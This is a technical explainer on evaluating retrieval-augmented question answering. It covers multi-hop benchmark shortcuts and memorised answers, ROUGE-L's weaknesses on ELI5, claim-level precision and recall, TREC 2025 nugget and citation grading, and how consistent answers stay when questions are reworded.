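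Li and colleagues did not test a single-hop benchmark, but their scores still limit how large the gap between single-hop and multi-hop questions can be. A system that gets about 90% on 2WikiMultiHopQA can trail its own trivia score by at most about 10 points, because no score can exceed 100%. The Llama baseline trailed by 28 points on exact match and 37 on relaxed match. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.2 could trail by at most 32 points, compared with 48 or 62 for Llama. The gap is therefore smaller for these systems than for Llama.

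Part of the improvement comes from easier conditions. The MuSiQue test used about 20,000 documents and the 2WikiMultiHopQA test used 10,000, while the Llama baseline searched all of Wikipedia. A small collection contains fewer passages that look right but belong to a different person or film. The judge also raises every score by accepting correct answers that exact match would reject.

Small models remain much weaker on multi-hop questions, even when they don't have to search a large collection for evidence. In *LMMR* (2026), a system built around the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B got 28.3% of MuSiQue's two-hop questions exactly right, choosing its evidence from the 20 paragraphs that come with each question.

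Flaws in the questions may also make a perfect score on MuSiQue impossible. When Trivedi and colleagues gave crowd workers 125 questions from each benchmark together with the paragraphs, the workers' token F1 was 78.0 on MuSiQue, 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 84.5 on HotpotQA. The workers lost some of these points through their own mistakes, and probably lost others because questions were ambiguous or because reasonable answers differed from the reference. The same flaws could explain part of the difference between a system's scores on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

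### One paragraph is often enough

A high score on a multi-hop benchmark shows that a model can chain facts only if the questions require chaining. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested HotpotQA with a model that could not combine information across paragraphs. It processed each paragraph separately with the question, produced an answer, and estimated how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then chose the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. In the distractor setting, which supplies ten paragraphs, it reached a token F1 of 67, while the best model on the public leaderboard at the time had about 70.

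One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, was set up to protect. The question is meant to take two hops, in which a reader first identifies the animal as the bonobo and then finds the name "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve. The model could often answer with even less of the question, and its score fell from 67 to 52 when the researchers kept only five words, starting from the question word.

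People can use the same shortcuts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions and withheld the paragraph for one of the two hops. The students scored 82, compared with 87 for others who saw all ten paragraphs. To find out why, the researchers examined 100 bridge questions. Only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question. Another 26 contained more clues than necessary. One of these describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an American industrialist who became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, which is unnecessary because the company had only one founder. Eight were ordinary single-hop questions, and the other four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

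Open search removes some of these shortcuts. Wikipedia describes thousands of animals, so a system can no longer answer the bonobo question by picking out the only animal mentioned. When the one-paragraph model was given paragraphs that a keyword search found in Wikipedia, its score fell from 67 to 38. Retrieving 500 paragraphs instead of ten raised it by less than a point. Adding the two gold paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53. Missing evidence therefore explains about half of the fall, and the larger number of plausible wrong answers explains the rest.

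The 26 questions with surplus clues and the eight single-hop questions need only one hop, even in open search, so about a third of HotpotQA's bridge questions do not test chaining. Comparison questions are less vulnerable to this problem. On those that clearly need two facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the one-paragraph model did little better than chance, which is high because there are only two candidates.

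Harder distractors did not solve the problem for long. When Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that their model was especially likely to draw wrong answers from, its score dropped from 67 to 47. After training on similar paragraphs, the model recovered to 60, although it was no better at combining two paragraphs.

### What MuSiQue's filters removed

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue to block such shortcuts. Their main filter tried each second question with the bridge entity deleted, and only 26.5% passed. They took the distractors from the gold paragraphs of other questions so that the relevant paragraphs would not stand out. They also kept every single-hop question, answer and gold paragraph in the training set out of the test set.

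The MuSiQue paper tested two models that saw only part of the input. One read a single paragraph, and the other read all the paragraphs but not the question. The paper also rebuilt MuSiQue without some of its safeguards. The scores below are token F1, and a low score means the benchmark is hard to cheat.

| Benchmark | One paragraph only | No question |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 | 18.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60.1 | 50.1 |
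| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 |
| MuSiQue without the bridge-entity and memory filters | 59.2 | 8.6 |
| MuSiQue with a random split into training and test questions | 85.1 | 69.5 |

A model could score 50 on 2WikiMultiHopQA without being given the question. It could also pick out the supporting paragraphs almost perfectly, which suggests that they look different from the distractors. Scores on MuSiQue are much lower, partly because of its filters and its careful split between training and test questions. The split matters because one single-hop question can appear in up to 100 chains, so a model that has learned its answer in training can reuse it in the test. The one-paragraph model still scored 32 on the finished benchmark, so some shortcuts remain.

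On MuSiQue, the strongest of the step-by-step models tested by Trivedi and colleagues, which answers a series of sub-questions in order, had a token F1 of 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. Under the chain argument, if 57.9 is the product of two equal hops, the score should be about 44 for three hops and 34 for four. Token F1 is not a probability, so this is only a rough check, but the actual decline is about as steep as expected.

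By contrast, a model that read all the paragraphs and answered the whole question at once scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. A shortcut that skips the earlier hops would produce this result, but the model may also have had trouble with two-hop questions for some other reason. In either case, an average score on MuSiQue does not show whether a system followed the chain. A score that falls from two hops to four is better evidence that it did.

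Results by question type show the same pattern. The comparison tables in *LMMR* include PER-QA, a system in which GPT-4o plans the steps and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers. It had a token F1 of 62.9 on HotpotQA overall but only 47.7 on 500 two-hop bridge questions. Easier questions raise the overall score and mask most of this weakness.

### Answers from memory

The models used to screen MuSiQue for questions answerable from memory were small by current standards, and later models store far more facts. The table lists scores for models given only the question. The rows use different metrics, so their scores are not directly comparable.

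| Model, without documents | Metric | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the MuSiQue study (2021) | Token F1 | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Exact match | 29.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | Exact match | 41 | 35 | 27 |
| o3 | LLM judge | not tested | 79.4 | 42.8 |

The GPT-4o-mini scores come from *Hi-Q* (2026). Without any documents, GPT-4o-mini answered 13.1% of MuSiQue questions exactly, while Llama answered 8% with five Wikipedia chunks. The samples differ and Llama's was small, but knowing more from training seems to help at least as much on this benchmark as a single round of search.

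The GPT-4o scores are from *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which treats correct answers without documents as a sign that the benchmark has leaked into the training data. With the documents, GPT-4o scored 69% on HotpotQA and 72% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so it could have obtained half or more of those scores from the question alone. Leakage is only one possible explanation, because a model trained on Wikipedia may know who wrote a novel without having seen the test question. Some of the correct answers must also come from guessing on yes/no and two-way comparison questions, which MuSiQue lacks.

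Fang and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. In the first, they kept the documents but changed each question to contradict the original, and allowed the model to answer "I don't know". On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%. The models may have memorized the answer, or they may have misread the new question and picked the most prominent name in the documents.

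In the second test, the researchers rewrote the passages that a model needed for its answer so that they contradicted what it had probably learned in training. Most models' scores then fell, by up to 30% on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. This suggests that the usual scores depend partly on memory, but the test probably overstates how much. The researchers chose from several rewrites the one that conflicted most with what the model had learned, and it may be reasonable for a model to disregard an implausible passage, such as one in which "Dubai" has become "Mars". Scores on HotpotQA fell less when the researchers used random replacement answers instead.

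Memory contributes most to the scores of the strongest models. In tests by Li and colleagues, o3 correctly answered 79.4% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions without documents and 90.4% with them. Retrieval added 11 percentage points there, 12 on FRAMES and 21 on MuSiQue. The high 2WikiMultiHopQA score therefore mainly reflects o3's memory, and MuSiQue is the better test of its search.

Without documents, GPT-4.1 scored 41.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA when it answered directly and 72.4% when it wrote out its reasoning first. It must have already known many of the facts and needed the written steps to combine them. These answers involve multi-hop reasoning, but the scores don't measure retrieval.

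Li and colleagues also recorded how often their system found every document that a question required. It did so for 46.0% of MuSiQue questions, yet GPT-4.1 answered 61.5% correctly. The model therefore answered at least 15% of all the questions correctly without the full set of documents, and the corresponding figure for 2WikiMultiHopQA is at least 16%. It may have remembered the missing fact, found it in a document that the benchmark does not list, or reached the answer without that hop.

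## How long-form answers are graded, and what ELI5 can show

An LLM judge passed 74% of the Llama baseline's ELI5 answers. That figure does not show whether the answers used the retrieved documents, and it is only as reliable as the judge. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found similar problems in earlier systems, including one they built.

### A leading system that ignored its documents

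Krishna and colleagues built a retriever that returned seven Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. ELI5 has no gold passages, so they trained the retriever on the Reddit answers. They trained it to give each question an embedding close to that of its own answer and far from those of thousands of other answers. They trained the generator, which had 486 million parameters, on books published before 1919 and then on ELI5.

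In April 2021 this system led a public ELI5 leaderboard with a ROUGE-L score of 23.2. The RAG system of Lewis and colleagues, which used the language model BART, scored 14.1. BART scored 17.4 with the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues and 20.6 with no documents.

The researchers tested whether retrieval helped their own system by replacing the seven retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2 on the validation questions. In blind comparisons, volunteers preferred the answer written from the retrieved paragraphs 40% of the time and the one written from random paragraphs 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. With 193 ratings, that difference could easily be chance. When the system used a setting that makes its wording more varied, volunteers preferred the answer from retrieved paragraphs 31% of the time and the one from random paragraphs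 37% of the time.

The vocabulary of the answers supports the same conclusion. About 34% of the nouns and numbers in answers written from retrieved paragraphs appeared in those paragraphs but not in the question. The overlap with the same retrieved paragraphs was still 32% when the generator had seen only random ones. Poor retrieval can't fully explain this, because the pattern held even when the retriever had found an article that annotators had marked as supporting the reference answer.

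Krishna and colleagues suggest two reasons. The Reddit answers share few words with the Wikipedia paragraphs, so training did little to make the generator use them. The generator had also seen many of the questions before, in the same or similar wording. For 300 validation questions, annotators looked at the seven most similar questions in the training set. In 81% of cases at least one asked approximately the same thing, and in every case at least one was on a similar topic. The annotators agreed only moderately. An automatic paraphrase detector, which missed many valid matches, found matches for 46% of the same questions, which is still a lot for a test that is supposed to use new questions.

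It is less clear how much this overlap raised the scores. The system's ROUGE-L was 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on the 53 without one. Either the overlap did not improve the answers or ROUGE-L could not detect the improvement.

### What ROUGE-L rewards

Because ROUGE-L only rewards shared words in the same order, a long text that mentions the right things can collect matches without explaining anything. Krishna and colleagues tested this by scoring texts that made no attempt to answer the question. These are the results on the validation questions:

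| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG system of Lewis and colleagues | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART with the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, compared with the other human answers | 21.2 |
| The system of Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |
| The best-scoring answer to any of seven similar training questions | 28.5 |

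Copying the question scored higher than both earlier retrieval systems. The new system scored higher than people did, but volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. For one question about shielding electronics, an unrelated answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, while the human answer scored 18.6.

Length explains part of this. The system's answers averaged 187 words, about three times as long as sample answers from a BART-based system, and its score fell when the researchers shortened its answers. The human score is also a little unfair to the humans, because Reddit users can see earlier answers and may try to add something new, so their answers probably overlap less than if each person had written alone.

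### Reading an ELI5 score today

A claim that RAG is reliable on ELI5 needs evidence that the answers are right and that retrieval helped. ROUGE-L provides neither, while a competent LLM judge can provide evidence that the answers are right. The judge's pass rate doesn't show that retrieval helped, because a model that answered entirely from memory could get the same one. Newer models were probably trained on many of the original Reddit threads, since these were on the open web.

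Running the same questions with random passages and with no passages would largely show whether retrieval contributes to the score. If the score does not drop, it reflects the model's memory. This control also matters for measuring consistency, because a system that ignores its documents will appear consistent even when reworded questions retrieve different ones.

The audit tested a small generator trained on answers that drew little on the supplied passages, so it does not show that current systems ignore what they retrieve. Developers now train models to follow instructions such as "use these documents", and on other long-form benchmarks, answers do improve when retrieval improves. Researchers also now often grade answers by checking individual claims and citations instead of counting shared words, and some use questions for which human assessors have judged the documents. Better grading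 does not remove the duplicate questions from ELI5, though. Krishna and colleagues recommended dividing the questions again, for example by keeping a whole subject such as sport out of the training set.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

An explanation can contain both truths and errors, and it can leave things out. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure these separately. A language model splits the answer into a set C of short claims that each make sense alone. It also extracts a set F of facts from documents retrieved for the question, and these are the facts a good answer should include. Then

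$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in } C \text{ that the documents support}}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{facts in } F \text{ that the answer covers}}{|F|}.$$

Suppose a system answers the jellyfish question with five claims:

- Jellyfish have no brain.
- Their nerve cells form a net through the body.
- Sense organs on the rim of the bell detect light.
- Jellyfish have existed for over 500 million years.
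- They have three hearts.

The documents support the first three claims. They do not mention the fourth, which is true, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. They contradict the last, which is true of octopuses. Precision is 3/5, or 60%, but the same answer would have scored 80% if the documents had included an article on fossils.

To measure recall, Jafari and colleagues draw a list of expected facts from the documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them to get the fact's weight.

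| Expected fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells form a net | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Sense organs on the rim detect light | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Nerve signals make the bell contract | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | No |
| Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | No |

The answer covers two of the four facts, so plain recall is 50%. Weighted recall divides the weight of the covered facts by the total weight, which gives 3.5/5.5, or 64%. If the answer had mentioned the box jellyfish's eyes instead of the nerve net, plain recall would still be 50%, but weighted recall would fall to 36%.

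A system can raise its recall by writing more, but its precision usually falls. Jafari and colleagues tested six models without retrieval on LongFact, a benchmark of prompts on 38 topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every expected fact and had the highest recall (44%) and the lowest precision (29%). GPT-4o-mini made fewer claims and had nearly the same recall (43%), with a precision of 39%. Three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact, although the researchers conclude that models are generally better at precision. For every model, the largest group of claims was those that the retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted, so a precision of 39% does not mean that the other 61% of claims were false.

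### When one claim decides the answer

When every claim counts equally, an answer can score well despite getting the question's main point wrong. A system asked how many planets are in the solar system might say nine, but nearly all of its claims would be true if it also correctly listed the eight planets and described their order and size.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how well automatic scores detect such errors. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in answer to each of 6,733 prompts, some of them from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. It then produced two altered copies of each paragraph, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it made false. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the first copy omitted the opening sentence, which named the Apache, and the second replaced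 "Apache" with "Sioux".

The researchers scored all three versions in the ordinary way and then again using only the vital claims and nuggets. A nugget is one piece of information that graders decide a good answer should contain, and it is vital if an answer would be inadequate without it. For questions with a single right answer, the scores in per cent were:

| Score | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
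|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital nuggets only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Ordinary precision did not fall when the answer to the question was missing, because it measures only the claims that are present. When the answer was false, ordinary precision fell by six points, while precision on vital claims fell by 24. Recall on vital nuggets dropped by nearly half when the key fact was missing.

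Importance is harder to judge when the prompt is open-ended. A biography has no single most important fact, so graders mark many nuggets as vital and almost every answer misses at least one. A check for missing vital nuggets flagged 91% of the open-ended answers from which something had been deleted, but it also flagged 87% of the unedited answers. Importance weighting therefore works best on long answers to short factual questions and less well on the explanations that long-form benchmarks are meant to test.

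### What automatic checkers miss

These scores also depend on the checker correctly separating supported claims from false ones. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of automatic checkers with the factual errors that clinicians marked in long answers to medical questions. For each claim, the checker retrieved ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million. A language model then classified the passages as supporting the claim, refuting it, giving no evidence or conflicting with one another.

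With the best of four retrievers and GPT-5.4 as the judge, the checker refuted only 25.6% of the errors in a subset that clinicians had double-checked. The figure rises to 55.8% if verdicts of "no evidence" and "conflicting" also count as flagging an error, but then more than half of the claims it flags are correct. On two benchmarks of scientific claims written from research papers, the same checker caught about 80% of false claims. The long medical answers were harder because a passage that settled the claim might be missing from the collection, hard to find among millions of others, or in need of interpretation. For example, to check a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, the model might have to convert from a passage that gives the dose per kilogram of body weight.

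GPT-5.4 caught the same share of errors when it used eight times as many reasoning tokens, and only 17.4% when it searched Google instead of the medical collection. A much smaller model, Mistral Small 3, caught 34.9%. However, only 64% of its written reasoning was sound at every step, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4, so some of its correct verdicts were probably luck. The double-checked subset had only 281 claims, too few for small differences between models to be informative.

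Errors of this size can make a system look much more accurate than it is. If 10% of the claims in an answer are false, and a checker catches a quarter of them and rejects no true ones, the measured precision will be 97.5% when the real figure is 90%. Errors about jellyfish may be easier to catch than errors about prenatal care, but confirming this would require comparing the checker with human experts on both kinds of question.

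### Nuggets and citations at TREC 2025

Few long-form evaluations use paid human assessors as extensively as the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs each year. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams answered 105 requests called narratives. One is about the effect of sport on society, particularly athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of sports. The organisers had language models write such narratives from groups of related search queries, because collecting enough real ones would have been laborious. Answers could be up to 400 words long, with citations for each sentence.

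Assessors graded the answers in two ways. For content, language models extracted short statements called nuggets from relevant documents. One nugget was "Athlete compensation is highly unequal and controversial". Assessors edited the nuggets, matched them to the parts of the narrative and judged whether each answer contained them. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains in full. A second score is the share of the narrative's parts for which the answer contains at least one complete nugget.

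To grade support, assessors compared each sentence with the first document it cited, giving 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences. One has full support, one has partial support and one has no citation, so the answer earns 1.5 points. Dividing by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5.

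The table shows six of the systems that assessors graded in both ways. The content scores cover 22 narratives and the support scores 17.

| System | Vital nuggets | Parts of the narrative covered | Support (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
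| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Kun-Third had the best content score of the hand-graded systems, but its cited documents gave little support to most of what it wrote. The answers from the system with the best support score contained almost none of the vital information. A system could get that result by staying very close to a few source sentences. The trade-off is not strict, since uema2lab_base did poorly on support without gaining much content, but no system scored above 0.5 on both vital nuggets and support.

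These scores probably understate the quality of the answers. A 400-word answer may not have room for every vital nugget, so a nugget score of 0.39 does not mean that 61% of the answer was wrong. Assessors also checked only the first citation, so a sentence that correctly combined two documents could get at most partial credit.

The organisers repeated the grading with language models to see whether they could replace the assessors. The models and assessors ranked whole systems similarly but agreed less on individual narratives. For content, agreement on vital nuggets was weakest when models did every step and strongest when people had edited the nuggets and a model only checked the answers against them.

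Even with the same edited nuggets, the model gave every one of the 20 hand-graded systems a higher score than the assessors did, by about nine points out of 100 on average. Kun-Third, for example, scored 0.39 for vital nuggets with the assessors and 0.48 with the model. Its support score was 0.36 with the assessors and 0.50 with GPT-OSS 120B, the model that graded support. An automatic grader may therefore be good enough to choose between two systems but still overstate how reliable both are. This caution applies to the 74% on ELI5, which comes from a language model alone.

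### How far better retrieval carries through

If long answers depend on their documents, a retriever that finds more of the expected nuggets should lead to answers that contain more of them. Samuel, Martin and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Relevance* by connecting 15 retrieval set-ups to several answering pipelines, all using the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored retrieval with a measure that rewards new nuggets near the top of the results and gives less credit for repeated ones. An automatic grader then counted the nuggets in each answer, including a nugget only if the answer cited a document containing it.

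The table gives the correlation between retrieval coverage and answer coverage across the 15 set-ups. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise exactly in line with each other. The first benchmark asks for reports based on foreign-language news, and the second asks shorter questions such as why trade-offs matter to a business.

| Pipeline | Searches | News reports | Shorter questions |
|---|---|---|---|
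| GPT-Researcher | One | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Researcher | Three | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Bullet List | Ten | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| LangGraph | Repeated, to fill gaps | 0.29 | Not tested |

With one search, retrieval quality predicts answer quality well. LangGraph reads what it has found, identifies what is missing and searches again, so the quality of any single search matters less. On the news reports, the drop from 0.81 to 0.29 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The middle two pipelines are too close to rank. Issuing more queries does not always weaken the link, as Bullet List's 0.87 on the shorter questions shows.

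On the news reports, LangGraph's answers covered 54% of the nuggets on average, compared with 56% for the one-search pipeline, so the weaker link did not mean better answers overall. With BM25 alone, the weakest retriever, LangGraph's answers covered 49%, compared with 45% for the one-search pipeline.

Variety among the documents also mattered. Within individual news topics, the coverage of the one-search answers correlated at 0.56 with the measure that penalises repetition, but at only 0.14 with an ordinary measure of document relevance. After the first relevant article about an event, more articles about the same event add little to a report. In a multi-hop chain, a duplicate of one hop's document cannot replace a missing document for another hop.

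### Failure by degrees

A system that misses one hop of the Napoleon question will usually get the date wrong. When retrieval misses a document needed for a long answer, the answer can be worse without being wrong. It may cover fewer points, or the model may fill the gap from memory with a claim that is true but not supported by the sources.

The experiments by Samuel and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference. On the news reports, BM25's top 20 documents contained 55% of the nuggets, while those of the best retrieval set-up contained 87%. The one-search pipeline's answers covered 45% of the nuggets with BM25 and 57% with the best set-up. If 55% and 87% were instead the chances of finding each document in a two-hop chain, the chance of finding both would rise from 30% to 76%. The pipeline was given 50 documents, so the difference in the nuggets available to it may have been smaller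 than these percentages suggest. Even so, its answers lost coverage gradually when retrieval was poor.

Plain RAG systems produce many answers of this mixed kind. In *ArbGraph*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small models five Wikipedia documents per question and asked for long answers. The answers covered about 54% of the expected facts. The documents supported only about 30% of the claims, and about 7% more were correct claims from the model's memory. At least half of the claims were wrong or unsupported, a category that includes both harmless additions and serious errors.

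Niu and colleagues dispute that errors in a long answer stay separate. A model bases each sentence partly on the previous ones, so once it has said that jellyfish have three hearts, it may go on to explain what each heart does. If such errors spread, long answers would be fragile in much the way chains are. Their method, which resolves contradictions between documents before the model starts writing, raised coverage to about 75%. This shows that resolving contradictions first can help, but they did not measure how often one false sentence led to another. The risk is probably greatest in explanations that build an argument and smallest in those that list separate causes.

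A partly correct answer may also be more dangerous than a wrong date. Someone who asks how jellyfish manage without a brain doesn't know which facts a good explanation should contain, so they won't notice if one is missing. An unsupported sentence reads just like a supported one, and a citation may make it look reliable even when it doesn't match the cited document.

The evidence for this is indirect. Krishna and colleagues' annotators spent an average of two minutes on each pair of answers and found partly correct answers especially hard to judge. Most were computer science students judging answers about history, politics or biology. In tests by Wanner and colleagues, automatic scores were less reliable for missing facts than for false ones. Neither study tested ordinary readers. A direct test would give people the altered Geronimo answers and record how many notice when the tribe is wrong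 or missing.

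## Experiments that reword the question

Researchers write several versions of each benchmark question, run them all through a RAG system and count how often the answers agree. Someone who cannot judge an explanation can also reword their question and see whether the answer changes. Rewording can change the answer because the retriever returns different documents or because the generator responds differently to the same ones.

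### Three measures of agreement

In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, the researchers use three scores to separate these causes. Let p₁ to pₙ be rewordings of a question, let R_i be the set of documents that the retriever returns for p_i, and let R₀ be the set for the original question. Retriever consistency is the average overlap between the sets for all pairs of rewordings:

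$$C_{\text{ret}} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{|R_i \cap R_j|}{|R_i \cup R_j|}.$$

The overlap J_ij, known as the Jaccard similarity, is the number of documents that two searches share divided by the number of distinct documents they return in total. If searches with two rewordings return five documents each and three are the same, there are seven distinct documents, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. With four shared documents it is 0.67, and with two it is 0.25.

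For end-to-end consistency, each rewording retrieves its own documents and the generator writes an answer y_i from them. The score is the average similarity s between the answers:

$$C_{\text{e2e}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} s(y_i, y_j)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad y_i = \text{LLM}(p_i, R_i).$$

Generator consistency is the same average, except that every rewording comes with the documents retrieved for the original question:

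$$y_i^{\text{fixed}} = \text{LLM}(p_i, R_0).$$

The researchers used five rewordings per question, which makes ten pairs. With greedy decoding, random word choice could not cause disagreement.

They measured similarity in two ways. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many words and short word sequences of one answer recur in the other. The second measure is a yes-or-no verdict from an LLM judge. For short answers, the judge only decides whether the two answers are consistent. For long answers, it must reply no if they give different information or address the question in different ways. Two good explanations of jellyfish can fail that test, so a percentage on ELI5 reflects a stricter standard than one on TriviaQA.

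### Keeping the meaning fixed

Rewordings are a fair test only if they ask the same thing as the original question. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B write them, and for short-answer questions they put the reference answer in the prompt and required every rewording to have exactly that answer. In early trials without the reference answer in the prompt, "What nationality was Person X?", whose answer was "American", became "What was the ethnic background of Person X?" A system that replied "Irish" to the second question might be right, but exact match would count it as wrong.

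On HotpotQA, the system's exact match was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on rewordings written with the reference answer in the prompt, and 27.4% on rewordings written without it. Leaving the answer out of the prompt would therefore have made the system look 9 points more sensitive to rewording than it was. It would probably have lowered the consistency scores too, since a rewording that changes a question's meaning should change the answer.

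A model that knows the answer could also hint at it when rewording the question. The researchers saw no rewording that revealed the answer, and the nearly equal accuracy suggests that any subtler hints helped little.

The prompt for ELI5 and Natural Questions did not include a reference answer. The researchers state that the problem does not arise with these datasets, but they do not report a test like the one on HotpotQA. If "How do jellyfish function without brains?" became "How do jellyfish survive without brains?", a good answer might cover feeding more and nerves less. Some of the disagreement on long-form questions may come from such shifts.

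### Different documents, same answer

The table gives the Llama system's results in per cent. The LLM judge assigned both consistency scores, and the fourth column is the difference between them.

| Benchmark | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency | Gain from fixing the documents | Document overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 | 88.5 | 10.7 | 32.5 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 | 71.9 | 9.4 | 46.0 |
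| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 | 76.4 | 10.9 | 52.4 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 | 69.7 | 21.5 | 36.6 |
| ELI5 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 11.4 | 27.1 |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 | 68.2 | 15.0 | 38.9 |

TriviaQA has less document overlap than any of the multi-hop benchmarks, yet its answers are the most stable, so low overlap alone cannot explain why multi-hop answers are less stable. Many Wikipedia passages could supply the fact that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City, for example, so it matters little which of them the retriever finds, and the model may be able to answer without them.

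2WikiMultiHopQA has the highest overlap. Its questions usually name a film or a person, and a rewording keeps the name, so the search probably returns the same article each time. The article for the second hop may also be missing each time, so high overlap doesn't mean the retriever finds what the question needs.

Keeping the documents the same when the question is reworded raises agreement by 21.5 points on MuSiQue, about twice the gain on most of the other benchmarks. This is consistent with a system that searches only once, because a small change in the results can determine which part of the chain of evidence the generator receives.

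Much of the disagreement between answers to reworded questions remains when the generator receives the same documents for each wording. On MuSiQue, 52% of answer pairs disagree when the system searches separately for each wording, and 30% disagree when the documents are the same. On HotpotQA, the share falls from 37.5% to 28%. The generator's sensitivity to wording therefore accounts for at least half of the disagreement on every benchmark.

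Much of the agreement on MuSiQue is between wrong answers. Only 11% of the answers to reworded MuSiQue questions contained the reference answer, so both answers in a pair can be right in at most 11% of pairs. Since 48% of pairs agreed, at least 37% agreed even though one or both answers did not match the reference, and usually neither did. With fixed documents, agreement rose to almost 70% while 15% of the answers matched the reference, so giving the generator the same documents mostly made it repeat the same mistakes.

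If the attempts were independent and a fifth of wrong answers coincided, the agreement formula would predict about 17% agreement on MuSiQue. The observed agreement is almost three times as high. Some systems stop at the bridge entity every time, which could explain the high agreement, but so could repeated statements that the documents do not contain the answer. The researchers did not sort the wrong answers by type.

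With about 100 questions per benchmark, each consistency score has a standard error of up to five points. TriviaQA scores higher than HotpotQA, and MuSiQue scores lower than ELI5, each by more than twice the standard error of the difference. The scores for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and ELI5 are too close to rank.

### A different model and a different judge

The ranking changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-3B as the generator and GPT-4o as the judge. They used the same retriever, so document overlap did not change.

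| Benchmark | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency | Gain from fixing the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.0 | 87.5 | 14.5 |
| HotpotQA | 63.6 | 77.3 | 13.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.6 | 70.7 | 8.1 |
| MuSiQue | 49.5 | 67.3 | 17.8 |
| ELI5 | 35.3 | 62.3 | 27.0 |

End-to-end consistency on the four short-answer benchmarks changed by less than five points. On ELI5 it dropped from 62.8% to 35.3%, well below the figure for MuSiQue. ELI5 also replaced MuSiQue as the benchmark on which fixed documents helped most.

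GPT-4o may be less likely than Llama-3.3-70B to rate two explanations as consistent when they make different points. Qwen, which is smaller than the Llama generator, may also follow the documents it receives more closely, so that different documents lead to different explanations. End-to-end consistency fell by 27.5 points and generator consistency by 12. A stricter judge alone would probably have lowered both by similar amounts, so the difference suggests that the generator contributed to the drop. Having one judge grade both sets of answers would show how much.

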